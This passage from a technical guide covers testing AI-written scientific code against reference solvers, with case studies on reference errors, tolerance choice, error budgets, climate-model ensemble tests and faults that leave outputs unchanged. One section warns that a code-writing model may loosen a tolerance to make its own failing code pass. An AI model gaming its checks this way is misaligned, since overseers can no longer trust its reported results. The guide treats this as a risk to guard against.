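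A reference solver's settings also affect its answer. For large tables, programs use iterative methods such as the Lanczos method, which starts from some state and applies H to it repeatedly. If the user stops it too early, the energy comes out too high. Some starting states can also lead it to the wrong level. In the two-spin example, H only multiplies the state (↑↑ − ↓↓)/√2 by −J, so a Lanczos program that starts in that state stays in it. The program returns −1, which is an eigenvalue but not the lowest one, with a residual of zero.

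In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a trap of this kind in SciCode, a widely used benchmark of research-level programming problems. One test asked for six Lanczos vectors, but its matrix and starting vector shared a mirror symmetry that allowed only four. They also ran each model's programs with two versions of the standard numerical libraries, and 7 to 9 of the 287 steps per model passed only because a pass with either version counted. A trustworthy reference result therefore needs a record of its conventions, settings and library versions.

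### Nine seismic packages

Few established programs have internal checks as good as those of exact diagonalization, and in direct comparisons their results have agreed poorly. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. Rival companies had written the packages in secret but had based large parts of them on the same published mathematics. In the abstract of their 1994 paper, Hatton and Andy Roberts wrote that they believed this was the largest N-version programming experiment anyone had performed (reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory, *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, 2021).

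Every package processed the same data through 14 published algorithms, each working on the output of the one before. A 46-page document fixed the order and all the settings. After reading the data from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, apart from two subtle errors that the comparison exposed. The spread was about 8% by the fourth stage and around 100% at the last, where a geologist would start to interpret the data. These figures exclude shifts of one or two time steps in some outputs, a common programming mistake, because Hatton corrected them before measuring the differences.

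Hatton also compared this disagreement with that from other causes:

| What was compared | Significant figures of agreement |
|---|---|
| Single-precision arithmetic | 6 |
| One package on different machines and compilers | 4 |
| One package while its developers keep changing it | 1–2 |
| Independently written packages | 1 |

Geologists relied on two or three figures for some of their conclusions. The third row shows the risk of updating a reference solver without rerunning old comparisons.

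Disagreement alone does not prove that there is a fault, so Hatton reported several discrepancies to the developers. In every case they found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. This is strong evidence that faults caused the discrepancies Hatton followed up, but weaker evidence about the rest. The faults had been there for some time, although every company had a quality system and a written testing policy.

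Taking a majority vote among the nine packages would not have produced a safe reference. One package was consistently poor, but apart from that, the furthest outlier changed from stage to stage, and the results clustered into distinct groups. The experiment is more than thirty years old and covers one industry, and few comparable experiments exist. Hatton later noted in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that researchers had put much more effort into counting defects than into measuring how they affect a program's output.

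### Seven years over supercooled water

If only two programs are compared and they disagree, there is no majority. In 2011 two groups of theorists, David Chandler and David Limmer at Berkeley and Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton, found that they disagreed about liquid water far below its freezing point. Both groups simulated ST2, a simplified model of the water molecule, and calculated its free energy, which has a separate low point, or basin, for each phase. The Princeton program produced two liquid basins, one at a higher density than the other, and the Berkeley program produced one. The results should have been identical, according to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018).

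Limmer and Chandler argued in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011), and in a second part with the same title (2013), that the Princeton group had stopped its simulations too early and mistaken slow freezing for a second liquid. The Princeton group made its program faster, ran it for longer and repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods, but still found two liquids. For a while reputation mattered a good deal. The chemist Austen Angell told Physics Today that "Chandler carried the bigger stick".

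In 2013 Jeremy Palmer, of the Princeton group, suggested that the Berkeley program had a bug. It took until 2016 to obtain the code and a few more months to find the fault, which lay in a method called *hybrid Monte Carlo*. The standard version repeats three steps:

1. Give the molecules random velocities.
2. Let them move for a short time under the laws of motion.
3. Accept the new arrangement with probability min(1, e^(−(ΔK + ΔU)/kT)), where ΔK and ΔU are the changes in kinetic and potential energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

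The rule in step 3 assumes that the velocities in step 1 follow the *Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution*, the natural spread of velocities at temperature T. The Berkeley program instead swapped the velocities of atoms between randomly chosen pairs of molecules, without properly accounting for the rigidity of ST2 molecules. Palmer, Poole and colleagues report in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water* that, with the temperature set to 300 K, the molecules started out moving from place to place as if at about 597 K and rotating as if at about 3 K. The average of the two is 300 K, so a check of the total kinetic energy at that point would have missed the error.

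The original Berkeley code reproduced the published result of one liquid, but it found two after Palmer and colleagues corrected the starting velocities. They published the diagnosis in 2018, a year after Chandler's death. Limmer still defended the method, saying that in principle nobody has to choose the starting velocities in one specific way. In *Notes on the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2017) agree, but show that other choices generally require a different acceptance rule. For a single particle on a spring, they prove that only the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution works with the standard rule, which the Berkeley code used.

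The comparison showed almost at once that something was wrong, but for years it could not show which program was at fault. If the Berkeley program had been the reference in a loop like Q-SAGE's, a correct candidate would have failed. Reading the papers would not have helped either, since the 2013 paper describes the velocities as Boltzmann distributed. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018) reports that once the Princeton group had the code, three consistency checks based on statistical mechanics easily detected the errors. This supports Trucano and colleagues' preference for testing a program directly, although without the disagreement probably no one would have looked so hard. The case is also a good reason to choose a reference whose source code is open.

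### Errors in benchmark answers

The reference answers in benchmarks for AI-written scientific code usually have a much shorter history than a commercial package, and recent audits have found many of them wrong. Hu and colleagues reworked the science in all 65 SciCode test problems and found 263 defects. They classed 33 as wrong reference answers and nine as invalid or irreproducible targets. The largest group, with 77 defects, was conventions that the reference followed but the problem never stated. In one problem, the reference had a wrong sign in a formula for rotations. Hu and colleagues could show this without a second program because the formula broke a mathematical property that every rotation must have.

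Of the 263 defects, 192 caused correct programs to fail, and only eight made a test too lenient. After the corrections, the twelve models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, with GPT-5.6 Sol going from 58% to 98%. Fixing wrong answers doesn't account for the whole rise, since Hu and colleagues also filled in missing instructions and loosened some tolerances. Only they reviewed the corrections. In the old scores, strong models from different companies had all stalled at about the same level. Anyone running a loop can look for this warning sign, and the reference is worth rechecking when several good candidates fail the same comparison.

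SciCode gave each model one attempt per step, so wrong references mostly led to false rejections. A loop with ten attempts could turn some of those rejections into false acceptances.

Expert review reduces these errors but does not remove them. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had already gone through several rounds of review with nine subject experts. *BenchGuard* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search it for inconsistencies and found 12 more defects, which the benchmark's creators confirmed. Some were in the instructions or the scoring, not in the reference programs. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, experts re-reviewed 50 tasks and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a reference solution come to see their own choices as obvious and forget to state them. Their tool costs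 under $15 for 50 complex tasks, but it raises many false alarms. Working from the task materials alone, no single model exceeded 58% precision, even on tasks with known defects, so an expert still has to judge each finding.

Errors in a reference can also spread to later research that relies on it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measured how well automated reviewers find faults in scientific code, using SciCode's tests to decide which programs were faulty. Because of the defects Hu and colleagues had found, it warned that some of the programs labeled faulty may have been correct.

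## Choosing the tolerance

Even when the reference solver is right, someone has to decide how close a candidate's output must be to the solver's. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the tolerance takes domain knowledge and that a bad choice would affect which programs passed in their study. They describe their own tolerances as "conservative" but do not give the values in the paper. The word could mean tight, to reject wrong programs, or loose, to avoid failing correct ones.

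### Absolute and relative differences

Most numerical comparisons use some version of this test, where c is the candidate's output and r is the reference's:

|c − r| ≤ τₐ + τᵣ × |r|

The absolute tolerance τₐ is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance τᵣ is a fraction of the reference value. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, accepts a difference of up to τₐ + τᵣ × |reference value|, with default values of τₐ = 10⁻⁸ and τᵣ = 10⁻⁵.

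An absolute tolerance makes sense only for numbers of a known size. With its default settings, NumPy treats 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ as equal, a problem described in its documentation. A relative tolerance doesn't work when the reference is exactly 0, because τᵣ × |r| is then also 0, and a candidate that prints 10⁻¹⁷ because of round-off fails.

Combining an absolute and a relative tolerance avoids the failure at zero but can still miss errors in arrays that mix large and small numbers. In one of NumPy's examples, the arrays (10¹⁰, 10⁻⁸) and (1.00001 × 10¹⁰, 10⁻⁹) count as equal. The first entries differ by 100,000, which is within the relative tolerance, and the second entries differ by a factor of ten, which is within the absolute tolerance. A single error figure for a whole array, such as CodePDE's nRMSE, can also hide errors in small entries. If the reference is (1000, 1) and the candidate prints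 (1000, 0), the relative error of the array is only about 0.001, even though the second entry is off by 100%. It is safer to give each quantity its own tolerance in its own units.

Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, proposed the comparison function now in Python's standard mathematics module. It uses the larger of the two tolerances instead of their sum, and its default absolute tolerance is zero. Barker argued that any other default would let some tests pass "totally inappropriately", whereas with this one a comparison with zero will fail the first time and prompt the user to choose a suitable tolerance. Barker also resolved to recheck many old tests that had relied on NumPy's default.

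A relative tolerance can be misleading even for numbers far from zero, if their size has little to do with the accuracy needed. The total energy of an iron atom is about −1,260 hartree. NumPy's default relative tolerance would allow an error of 0.0126 hartree, about eight times the threshold for chemical accuracy. An absolute tolerance suits chemists better because they mostly care about small differences between large energies.

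Barker sets the default relative tolerance to 10⁻⁹, reasoning that a good algorithm should lose no more than about half of the sixteen available digits. This default is sensible for general use, but Barker warns against relying on the function to test a numerical algorithm's accuracy without a careful analysis of how errors build up.

### An error budget

Even a correct program makes some numerical error. Two correct programs can differ by as much as the sum of their errors, so the tolerance should be at least that large. It should also be smaller than any error that would matter to the person using the result, and smaller than the effect of the faults the test is meant to catch. If no tolerance meets all these conditions, the developer needs a more accurate program or a different test input.

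The budget has four main entries: discretization, iteration, round-off and, for programs that use random numbers, sampling. Suppose a candidate for the two-spin example starts with both spins up and repeatedly multiplies the state by e^(−δH), where δ is a small step. Each multiplication makes the lowest-energy part of the state grow by a factor of e^(−δE₀), which is faster than any other part grows, so after many steps the growth rate gives E₀. To keep each step simple, the program applies the coupling and the field one after the other instead of together. For J = 1, h = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a correct program has this budget:

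| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Discretization, from applying the coupling and the field separately | 0.0012 |
| Iteration, if the program stops once a step changes the energy by less than 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Round-off | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Sampling | none |

Each step removes only about 8% of the remaining error, so the iteration error is about twelve times the last change in the energy. A program that stops when the energy changes by 0.00001 therefore has an iteration error of about 0.00012, though it is easy to assume that the result is accurate to 0.00001.

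The total is about 0.0013. The first two errors have opposite signs here and partly cancel, but the program still misses the exact energy by slightly more than 0.001. A tolerance of 0.001, which worked well in the invented run of the loop, would therefore reject this correct program. Halving δ cuts the discretization error to a quarter, or 0.0003. It also doubles the iteration error to 0.0002, because each smaller step makes less progress. The total is then about 0.0005, and the program passes. Raising the tolerance to 0.0015 would also have let the program pass, but it would have let through any fault with an effect of that size too.

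Sampling is often the largest source of error. If a program averages N independent samples with standard deviation σ, the average typically differs from the true value by about σ/√N, called the *standard error*. Reducing the standard error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

### One tolerance, two kinds of mistake

A weak field makes the choice of tolerance much harder. For J = 1 and h = 0.05, the lowest energy of the two spins is −√1.01, or −1.00499. A program that leaves out the field entirely returns −1. It is wrong by only 0.00499, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.01. At h = 0.5, the same program is wrong by 0.414 and fails by a wide margin. Two faults from the invented run behave in the same way:

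| Fault | Error at h = 0.5 | Error at h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the field on both spins | 0.4142 | 0.0050 |
| Leaves out the field on the second spin | 0.2962 | 0.0037 |
| Treats the two spins as independent | 0.1642 | 0.0025 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, all three faulty programs fail in the strong field and pass in the weak one. Leaving out the field causes an error of √(J² + 4h²) − J, or roughly 2h²/J when h is small. This error stays within 0.01 for any field up to about 0.07. A relative tolerance of 1% would give almost the same results, because the energy is close to 1.

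Suppose a correct program estimates the same energy from 10,000 random samples with a standard deviation of 1. Its standard error is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A normally distributed estimate falls more than one standard error from the true value about 32% of the time, so the tolerance of 0.01 rejects this correct program in nearly a third of its runs, while always accepting the incorrect program with no field.

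The test is even less useful if both programs are noisy. With the same sampling noise, the program with no field passes about 62% of the time, compared with 68% for the correct one. The loop would also treat chance failures as errors in the code. The correct program would pass two times out of three if it were rerun with new random numbers and no other change, so the model's next edit after a failure would probably appear to have fixed it. In ten turns, either program would almost certainly pass at least once.

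More samples would separate the two programs. Placing the cutoff halfway between their energies would give a tolerance of 0.0025. About 1.4 million samples would reduce the standard error to a third of that, and each program would then get the wrong verdict less than 0.3% of the time. Testing at h = 0.5 instead takes far less computation. With the original 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.03, or three standard errors, a correct program fails about once in 370 runs, and a program with any of the three faults in the table fails practically every time.

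If the user cares about the weak field, it helps to compare the part of the energy that comes from the field. That part is −0.00499 in the reference and zero in the program without a field. A relative tolerance of 10% on that part would catch the omission, provided the candidate is accurate enough to resolve a value this small.

### Why correct programs disagree in the last digits

Round-off is the smallest entry in the example's budget, but because of it, two correct programs that use the same method seldom print exactly the same number. The order in which a program adds numbers can change the result in double precision, though not in exact arithmetic. For example, in double precision (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

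This is common in parallel programs, which split a long sum among many processors and often combine the partial sums in whatever order they arrive. *Comparing floating-point numbers for equality*, from the documentation for the parallel programming language Futhark, gives such sums as a particular reason to avoid tests for exact equality. Compilers can also change the arithmetic by reordering operations, keeping some intermediate results at higher precision, or using a *fused multiply-add*, which multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two.

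Exact equality is still useful for detecting unreliable hardware. *Correctness Verification Infrastructure for HPC Codes*, a set of instructions for coding agents working on supercomputer programs, recommends running each computation twice and comparing the results bit for bit. The second run has to add its numbers in the same order as the first, or the test will report hardware faults that do not exist. Bit-for-bit comparison only works when the program, the machine and the order of operations are all the same, which is never true of a candidate and an independent reference solver.

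Rounding differences are usually harmless, but subtracting nearly equal numbers can greatly magnify them. Siegfried Rump constructed a formula that evaluated to 1.172603 in single precision on an IBM mainframe and 1.1726039400531 in double precision. Extended precision gave the same digits and a few more. The correct value is −0.827396. Two programs that evaluated the formula in the same way would agree to many digits, and both would have the wrong sign. Even a very tight tolerance would not catch the error, because both outputs contain it.

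### Rounding that changes a decision

In the cases so far, a small rounding error has produced a small difference in the output. The difference can be much larger when the program uses a rounded number to decide what to do next. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nobody can guarantee that separately written versions of a program will make the same decisions in this situation. Correct versions can therefore produce completely different outputs.

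For example, two programmers might each write a simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 until time reaches 1. One adds 0.1 to the clock after every step. The computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, so after ten additions the clock reads 0.9999999999999999, and the program takes an eleventh step. The other multiplies the number of steps by 0.1, gets exactly 1 after ten steps, and stops. Both followed the specification, and their clocks differ by about one part in 10¹⁶ after ten steps, but the first simulation runs 10% longer than the second.

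Here, comparing the clock with 0.999999 instead of 1 would solve the problem, because the programmer knows which values the clock can take. In general, though, two programs can still compute values just above and just below the new threshold.

In *Extended Precision Problem*, Jackson describes inheriting a physics simulation in which hard spheres moved at random until they just touched. The code repeatedly compared the distance between two spheres with the contact distance and relied on getting a consistent answer. But a processor may hold a number at higher precision in one place than in another, so two values that should be equal can compare as different.

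In a loop like Q-SAGE's, this problem mainly causes false rejections, and no reasonable tolerance prevents them. If a program that otherwise agrees with the reference shows a suspiciously large difference, the two programs may have taken different branches, which is worth checking. A developer can also choose test inputs that keep the deciding numbers well away from their thresholds, but those tests won't cover decisions near the thresholds.

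### Chaotic systems

In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially even if the two programs make all the same decisions. Two simulations that start a distance d₀ apart are separated by roughly d₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate. They exceed a tolerance τ at about

t = ln(τ/d₀)/λ

The logarithm means that more precision buys little time. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays the disagreement by only 6.9/λ.

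Repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x) produces chaos, and a small difference roughly doubles with each step. One program might calculate 4x(1 − x) and another 4x − 4x², which is algebraically equal. Their values agree to about sixteen digits at first but are unrelated after fifty or sixty steps. Over a long run, however, both average about 0.5. Testing such programs means comparing their values early, before the difference has grown, or comparing statistics such as this average.

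Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, describe a 1997 test that climate modellers used to compare simulations over the first few days. The test measured how fast a tiny temperature change grew on a trusted machine and required rounding differences on a new machine to grow no faster. It stopped working for the newer atmosphere model, in which even tiny changes exceeded the limits within the first few time steps.

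### The ensemble test for a climate model

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Its developers often need to know whether a new compiler, computer or rewritten routine has changed the simulated climate. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) explains that they can't check this by requiring identical output, because legitimate changes also alter the output. Previously, the team would simulate several hundred years, typically 400, on both the old and the new setup, and a senior climate scientist would decide whether the results looked alike.

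Baker and colleagues replaced that judgement with a statistical test, which gets its tolerance from the model's own variability:

1. Run the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year, each time changing the starting temperatures by a random amount of about 10⁻¹⁴.
2. Average each of 120 output variables over the year and the whole globe.
3. Use *principal component analysis* to combine these variables, many of which rise and fall together, into uncorrelated quantities called components. Record the spread of the first 50 components across the 151 runs.
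4. Run the new version three times. A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the accepted average.
5. Reject the new version if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The combinations matter because each variable can look normal on its own when the combination does not. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heavy rain with no clouds. Either could occur in an ordinary run, but the two would not occur together.

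The last step looks complicated, but it keeps false rejections rare. A normally distributed component falls more than two standard deviations from its average with probability r = 0.0455. If one such component were enough for a failure, a correct version with 50 components would fail a single run about 90% of the time. The chance that a particular component fails at least two runs out of three is much smaller:

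p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

For n components, the chance that at least three of them do so is

1 − Σₖ₌₀² C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of n. For n = 50 this is about 0.35%. It assumes perfectly normal components with exactly known spreads, and Baker and colleagues aimed for 0.5% in practice.

They tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew, and on some they were unsure about:

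| Change | Versions tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, optimization or threading changes that should be harmless | 5 | 0 |
| Settings that climate scientists expected to alter the climate | 11 | 10 |
| Other computers that CESM supports | 9 | 3 |
| More aggressive compiler optimization | 3 | 1 |

The one altered setting that passed controls how the model smooths out small-scale motion. It probably affected extremes such as heavy rainfall, which have little effect on a yearly global average. The three rejected computers were borderline, with four or five failing components when three are enough for rejection. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of them, some sets of runs passed and others failed, so it remained unclear whether anything was wrong. The rejected compiler setting failed by a wide margin, with 38 failing components.

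The method has also found faults that nobody planted. An early version of the test failed decisively on the computer Mira and passed everywhere else. Investigating the failure revealed that the code that simulates clouds had an error affecting only machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the others. Later, a new sea-ice component that was supposed to leave the simulated climate unchanged failed on every supported platform, and developers found several errors in it that its own tests had missed.

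A 2018 follow-up, *Nine time steps*, shortened the runs from a simulated year to nine time steps, or four and a half simulated hours. Price-Broncucia and colleagues then worked out how to choose the settings for other models. For a newer CESM with 275 usable output variables, they needed 130 components. With that many components, the old limit of two standard deviations would have produced too many false rejections, so they widened it to 2.24 and increased the number of accepted runs to 1,800.

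They also showed that an ordinary tolerance can fail to distinguish correct chaotic code from faulty code. They rewrote a small routine in an atmosphere model called MPAS-A twice, once correctly and once with an off-by-one error. After six simulated hours, the root-mean-square difference in horizontal wind from the original code was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one. Nobody could have known in advance to set a tolerance between those two numbers. The ensemble test rejected the correct version in 0.22% of trials and the faulty one in 100%.

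A rejection does not show which version is right, or even that either contains a mistake. Changing compilers or the number of processors led to rejections in less than 0.5% of trials, but turning on fused multiply-add did so in 88%. In theory, that option makes the arithmetic more accurate, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues do not know exactly why it has such a large effect. The test can also miss a fault that only moves rain or heat from one place to another, because it compares global averages. *HECT* (2020) proposes using classifiers instead to tell the two sets of runs apart, without averaging over the globe first.

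These tests compare two versions of the same model. A candidate written from scratch would probably fail even if it were correct, because its discretization would differ from the reference's and the test is sensitive enough to detect the difference. In MPAS-A, the test rejected every 10% change to the four settings that Price-Broncucia and colleagues tried, and for one of them it rejected a change of 0.1%. For AI-written code, the useful part of the method is measuring the reference's natural spread before setting the tolerance. The developer would still have to add an allowance for the discretization errors of both programs.

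### Fixing the tolerance before the results

People are most tempted to loosen a tolerance when a promising program has just missed it. Suppose the tolerance for the weak-field example is 0.001 and a candidate prints −1, which is off by half a percent. If someone decides that this is close enough and raises the tolerance to 0.01, the candidate passes even though it ignores the field. Any program can pass if the tolerance is raised to fit its error, so such a pass is no evidence that the program is correct.

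Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project took its 0.1% target from the established programs, so it was clear that Claude's program, which reached 1% agreement, had missed it. If someone had chosen the tolerance at the end, 1% might well have seemed good enough.

The person who will use the result can best judge how large an error would matter, and someone who knows the numerical methods can estimate the errors in the budget. Sometimes a limit follows directly from the physics. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, lists its pass criteria in physical units. In a control run, for example, the average energy imbalance must be below 0.5 watts per square metre, and rainfall and evaporation must match to within 0.05 millimetres a day. Anyone can check whether such limits are reasonable without seeing any model's scores.

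The model that writes the candidate should not set the tolerance, because loosening the check may be easier than fixing the code, and agents that write their own checks can make them too loose. Barker's approach, in which the first failure prompts the user to pick a value, calls for caution for the same reason. It works if the user picks the value from knowledge of the problem, but in an automated loop the model may pick it, after the failed check has shown how large a tolerance its code needs to pass.

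CESM mostly separates setting the limits from testing against them. Its software engineers run the accepted ensemble and include a summary of it with each version of the code, so someone testing a new computer normally does not choose the limits, although the software lets them change the settings. When the borderline computers failed, Baker and colleagues did not change the criteria and ran more simulations to find out why.

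A tolerance can still turn out to be wrong. Hu and colleagues loosened some of SciCode's tolerances when they corrected the benchmark, and a developer may find that the discretization error is larger than the value in the error budget. The developer should change the tolerance only for a reason that comes from the budget and holds for every candidate, regardless of the latest candidate's output. It also helps to rerun the earlier candidates and a few seeded faults with the new tolerance. If a program that omits the field now passes at every field strength in the test, the tolerance is too loose or the test needs a stronger field.

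## Faults that the compared numbers do not show

A tighter tolerance helps catch a fault only if the fault changes the compared numbers. Some faults don't change them, so the candidate would pass even with a tolerance of zero.

A test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, that code produces a wrong value inside the program, and the wrong value changes the output. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) called these steps execution, infection and propagation, and proposed a way to estimate the probability of each.

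Any of the steps can fail in the two-spin example. Suppose one program has a mistake in code that runs only when h = 0, so a test at h = 0.5 never runs it. Another program uses J² in place of J. It runs the faulty line every time, but J² equals J when J = 1, the value in every example so far. At J = 2 and h = 0.5, it would return −4.123 instead of −2.236. A program that reverses the sign of the field calculates the wrong state but prints the right energy.

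Tests at h = 0 and J = 2 would expose the mistakes in the special case and in J². The program with the reversed field prints the right energy for every J and h, so the developer has to compare something other than the energy to expose its mistake.

### How a wrong value disappears

Testers call it *failed error propagation* when a fault produces a wrong value inside a program but the output is still correct. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. A later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. If the input is 5, the correct program gets 7 and the faulty one gets 15, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3. If the input is 4, they get 6 and 12, which leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the fault shows in the output.

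The error disappears because two different values lead to the same result, which Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, call a *collision*. Collisions become more likely as a program condenses many possible states into few possible outputs. Their measure of this, *squeeziness*, is the amount of information lost between input and output. It uses the entropy S of a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x):

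S(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Squeeziness = S(input) − S(output)

*An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) gives the example of a program that multiplies the numbers rolled on two dice. The 36 possible rolls are equally likely, so the input has an entropy of log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. There are only 18 possible products, some more likely than others, and their entropy is 4.04 bits. The program therefore loses 1.13 bits, or 22% of the information. If a fault earlier in the program turned a roll of 2 and 6 into 3 and 4, the product would still be 12.

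The percentage of information lost is more useful than the number of bits for comparing programs whose input ranges differ. In simulations by Clark and colleagues, the percentage tracked the probability of collisions closely, while the number of bits sometimes hardly tracked it. Patel and colleagues then seeded faults in 18 C programs and ran each program on 5,000 random inputs. The percentage of information a program lost had a rank correlation of 0.77 with how often wrong values disappeared before reaching the output. The programs averaged fewer than 40 lines, so it is unclear how well this result applies to a large solver. Clark's *An Analysis of the Relationship between Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation* describes an earlier experiment with 20 programs and about seven million test cases, in which a related measure reached a correlation of 0.956.

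By this standard, many scientific programs are hard to test. Exact diagonalization of 20 spins produces a state described by about a million numbers, but the program may print only the state's energy.

Estimates of how often errors disappear range from about 5% to 78%, partly because researchers have used different definitions and mostly studied seeded faults. Jahangirova and colleagues measured the rate for 386 real faults in Java programs. It was 0% when they checked the results of each faulty function as soon as it finished. When they checked only the final output for 132 of these faults, all in a program that compresses JavaScript code, the rate rose to 11.4%. That program outputs a whole file of code, so the rate is probably higher for a solver that prints one energy.

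They recommend checking intermediate steps when testing a whole program, as Claude did when it compared its cosmology program with CLASS.

### Sign errors that leave the energy unchanged

The lowest energy of the two spins, E₀ = −√(J² + 4h²), depends only on the squares of J and h. A program that reverses the sign of h or of the coupling J therefore gets exactly the same energy.

Two other quantities reveal these faults. One is the *magnetization* X₁ + X₂, which measures how strongly the spins lean along the field. The other is Z₁Z₂, which measures whether they point the same way. Their average values follow from a standard result in quantum mechanics, the Hellmann-Feynman theorem: if a setting in H changes slightly, the energy changes by the average of the corresponding change in H. Since H contains −h(X₁ + X₂) and −J Z₁Z₂,

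⟨X₁ + X₂⟩ = −dE₀/dh = 4h/√(J² + 4h²)

⟨Z₁Z₂⟩ = −dE₀/dJ = J/√(J² + 4h²)

where the angle brackets denote an average. If a program reverses the sign of a term in H, the matching average changes sign too. For J = 1 and h = 0.5:

| Program | Energy | X₁ + X₂ | Z₁Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.414 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Reverses the field | −1.414 | −1.414 | 0.707 |
| Reverses the coupling | −1.414 | 1.414 | −0.707 |
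| Reverses both | −1.414 | −1.414 | −0.707 |

Comparing all four energy levels instead of only the lowest would not reveal a reversed sign on the coupling J or the field h, because the other levels are −J, +J and +√(J² + 4h²), and reversing either sign gives the same set. Comparing the magnetization reveals the reversed field but not the reversed coupling.

Even comparing the probabilities of the four arrangements ↑↑, ↑↓, ↓↑ and ↓↓ would not reveal the reversed field. The correct state is a superposition of a and b, the two symmetric combinations used to solve the problem by hand. Reversing the field changes only the sign of the coefficient of b, and the probabilities depend on the squares of the coefficients.

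Whether the reversed field matters depends on what the program is for. Some physicists write H with +h, and either sign works for someone who needs only the energy. But anyone who wants to know which way the spins lean would get the opposite answer, even though the program passed its test.

### A good energy from the wrong state

A program can also have the right H and return the wrong state. In a weak field, with J = 1 and h = 0.05, the lowest energy is −1.00499 and the next level is −1. A program that returns the second level is off by 0.00499, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.005. Its state, (↑↑ − ↓↓)/√2, has no overlap with the right one. The magnetization is 0 when it should be 0.199, and X₁X₂ is −1 when it should be +1. The Lanczos program that starts in this state and never leaves it would make this mistake.

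How much a good energy reveals about the state depends on the gap between the two lowest levels, E₀ and E₁. Any state is a mixture of the eigenstates of H, with probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Its average energy is

E = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …

Every level after the lowest is at least E₁, so

E ≥ p₀E₀ + (1 − p₀)E₁

Subtracting E₀ from both sides and dividing by the gap gives

1 − p₀ ≤ (E − E₀)/(E₁ − E₀)

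Here p₀ is the overlap probability, the share of the candidate's state that is the right state. One minus that share is at most the energy error divided by the gap. For the two spins, a pass guarantees the following overlap, if the reference is exact:

| Field | Gap | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.5 | 0.4142 | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| h = 0.05 | 0.0050 | No guarantee | 80% | 98% |

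A strong field is therefore a better test for two spins, but this does not hold for larger systems. In a row of ten spins, each coupled to its neighbours, the gap at h = 0.5 is only about 0.0015. A tolerance of 0.001 guarantees an overlap of just 32%.

The bound also assumes that E is the true average of the correct H in the candidate's state. A program with the field reversed calculates its energy from the wrong H, so its energy error is zero at h = 0.5 even though its overlap with the right state is only 50%.

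Even when the overlap is high, other quantities can be much less accurate than the energy. If a small fraction ε² of the state is wrong, the energy error is proportional to ε², but the errors in most other averages can be proportional to ε, which is much larger. Suppose a candidate at h = 0.5 mixes a and b in slightly the wrong proportions, so that its energy is 0.001 too high. Its overlap is above 99.9%, but its magnetization could be 1.36 instead of 1.41, an error about fifty times the energy error. Anyone who needs the magnetization should compare it directly, with its own tolerance.

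### Seeding faults to test the comparison

A developer can find out what a comparison misses by putting faults into a correct program and seeing which ones go undetected. Hook (2009), in *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software*, did this with eight small numerical routines and 1,155 tests. Hook used MATmute, a tool that makes copies of a MATLAB program with one small change in each. Researchers doing this kind of study traditionally check only whether a test detects a fault, but Hook also looked at how large an error each fault caused, since scientists have to allow some error.

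The main measure was the *detection score*, the number of faults a set of tests detects at a given tolerance, divided by the number that are detectable at all. In *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, Hook and Kelly (2009) concluded that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults, and that reducing the tolerance often helps more than running more tests. Hook's thesis also found that a reference is of doubtful value once its uncertainty exceeds about 80% of the expected output. That limit is loose, which suggests that many of the seeded faults caused very large errors. In *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, Kelly, Gray and Shao confirmed the effect of the tolerance using a series of small MATLAB functions. They recommend starting with random inputs and then adding tests designed for the boundaries in the physics and the code.

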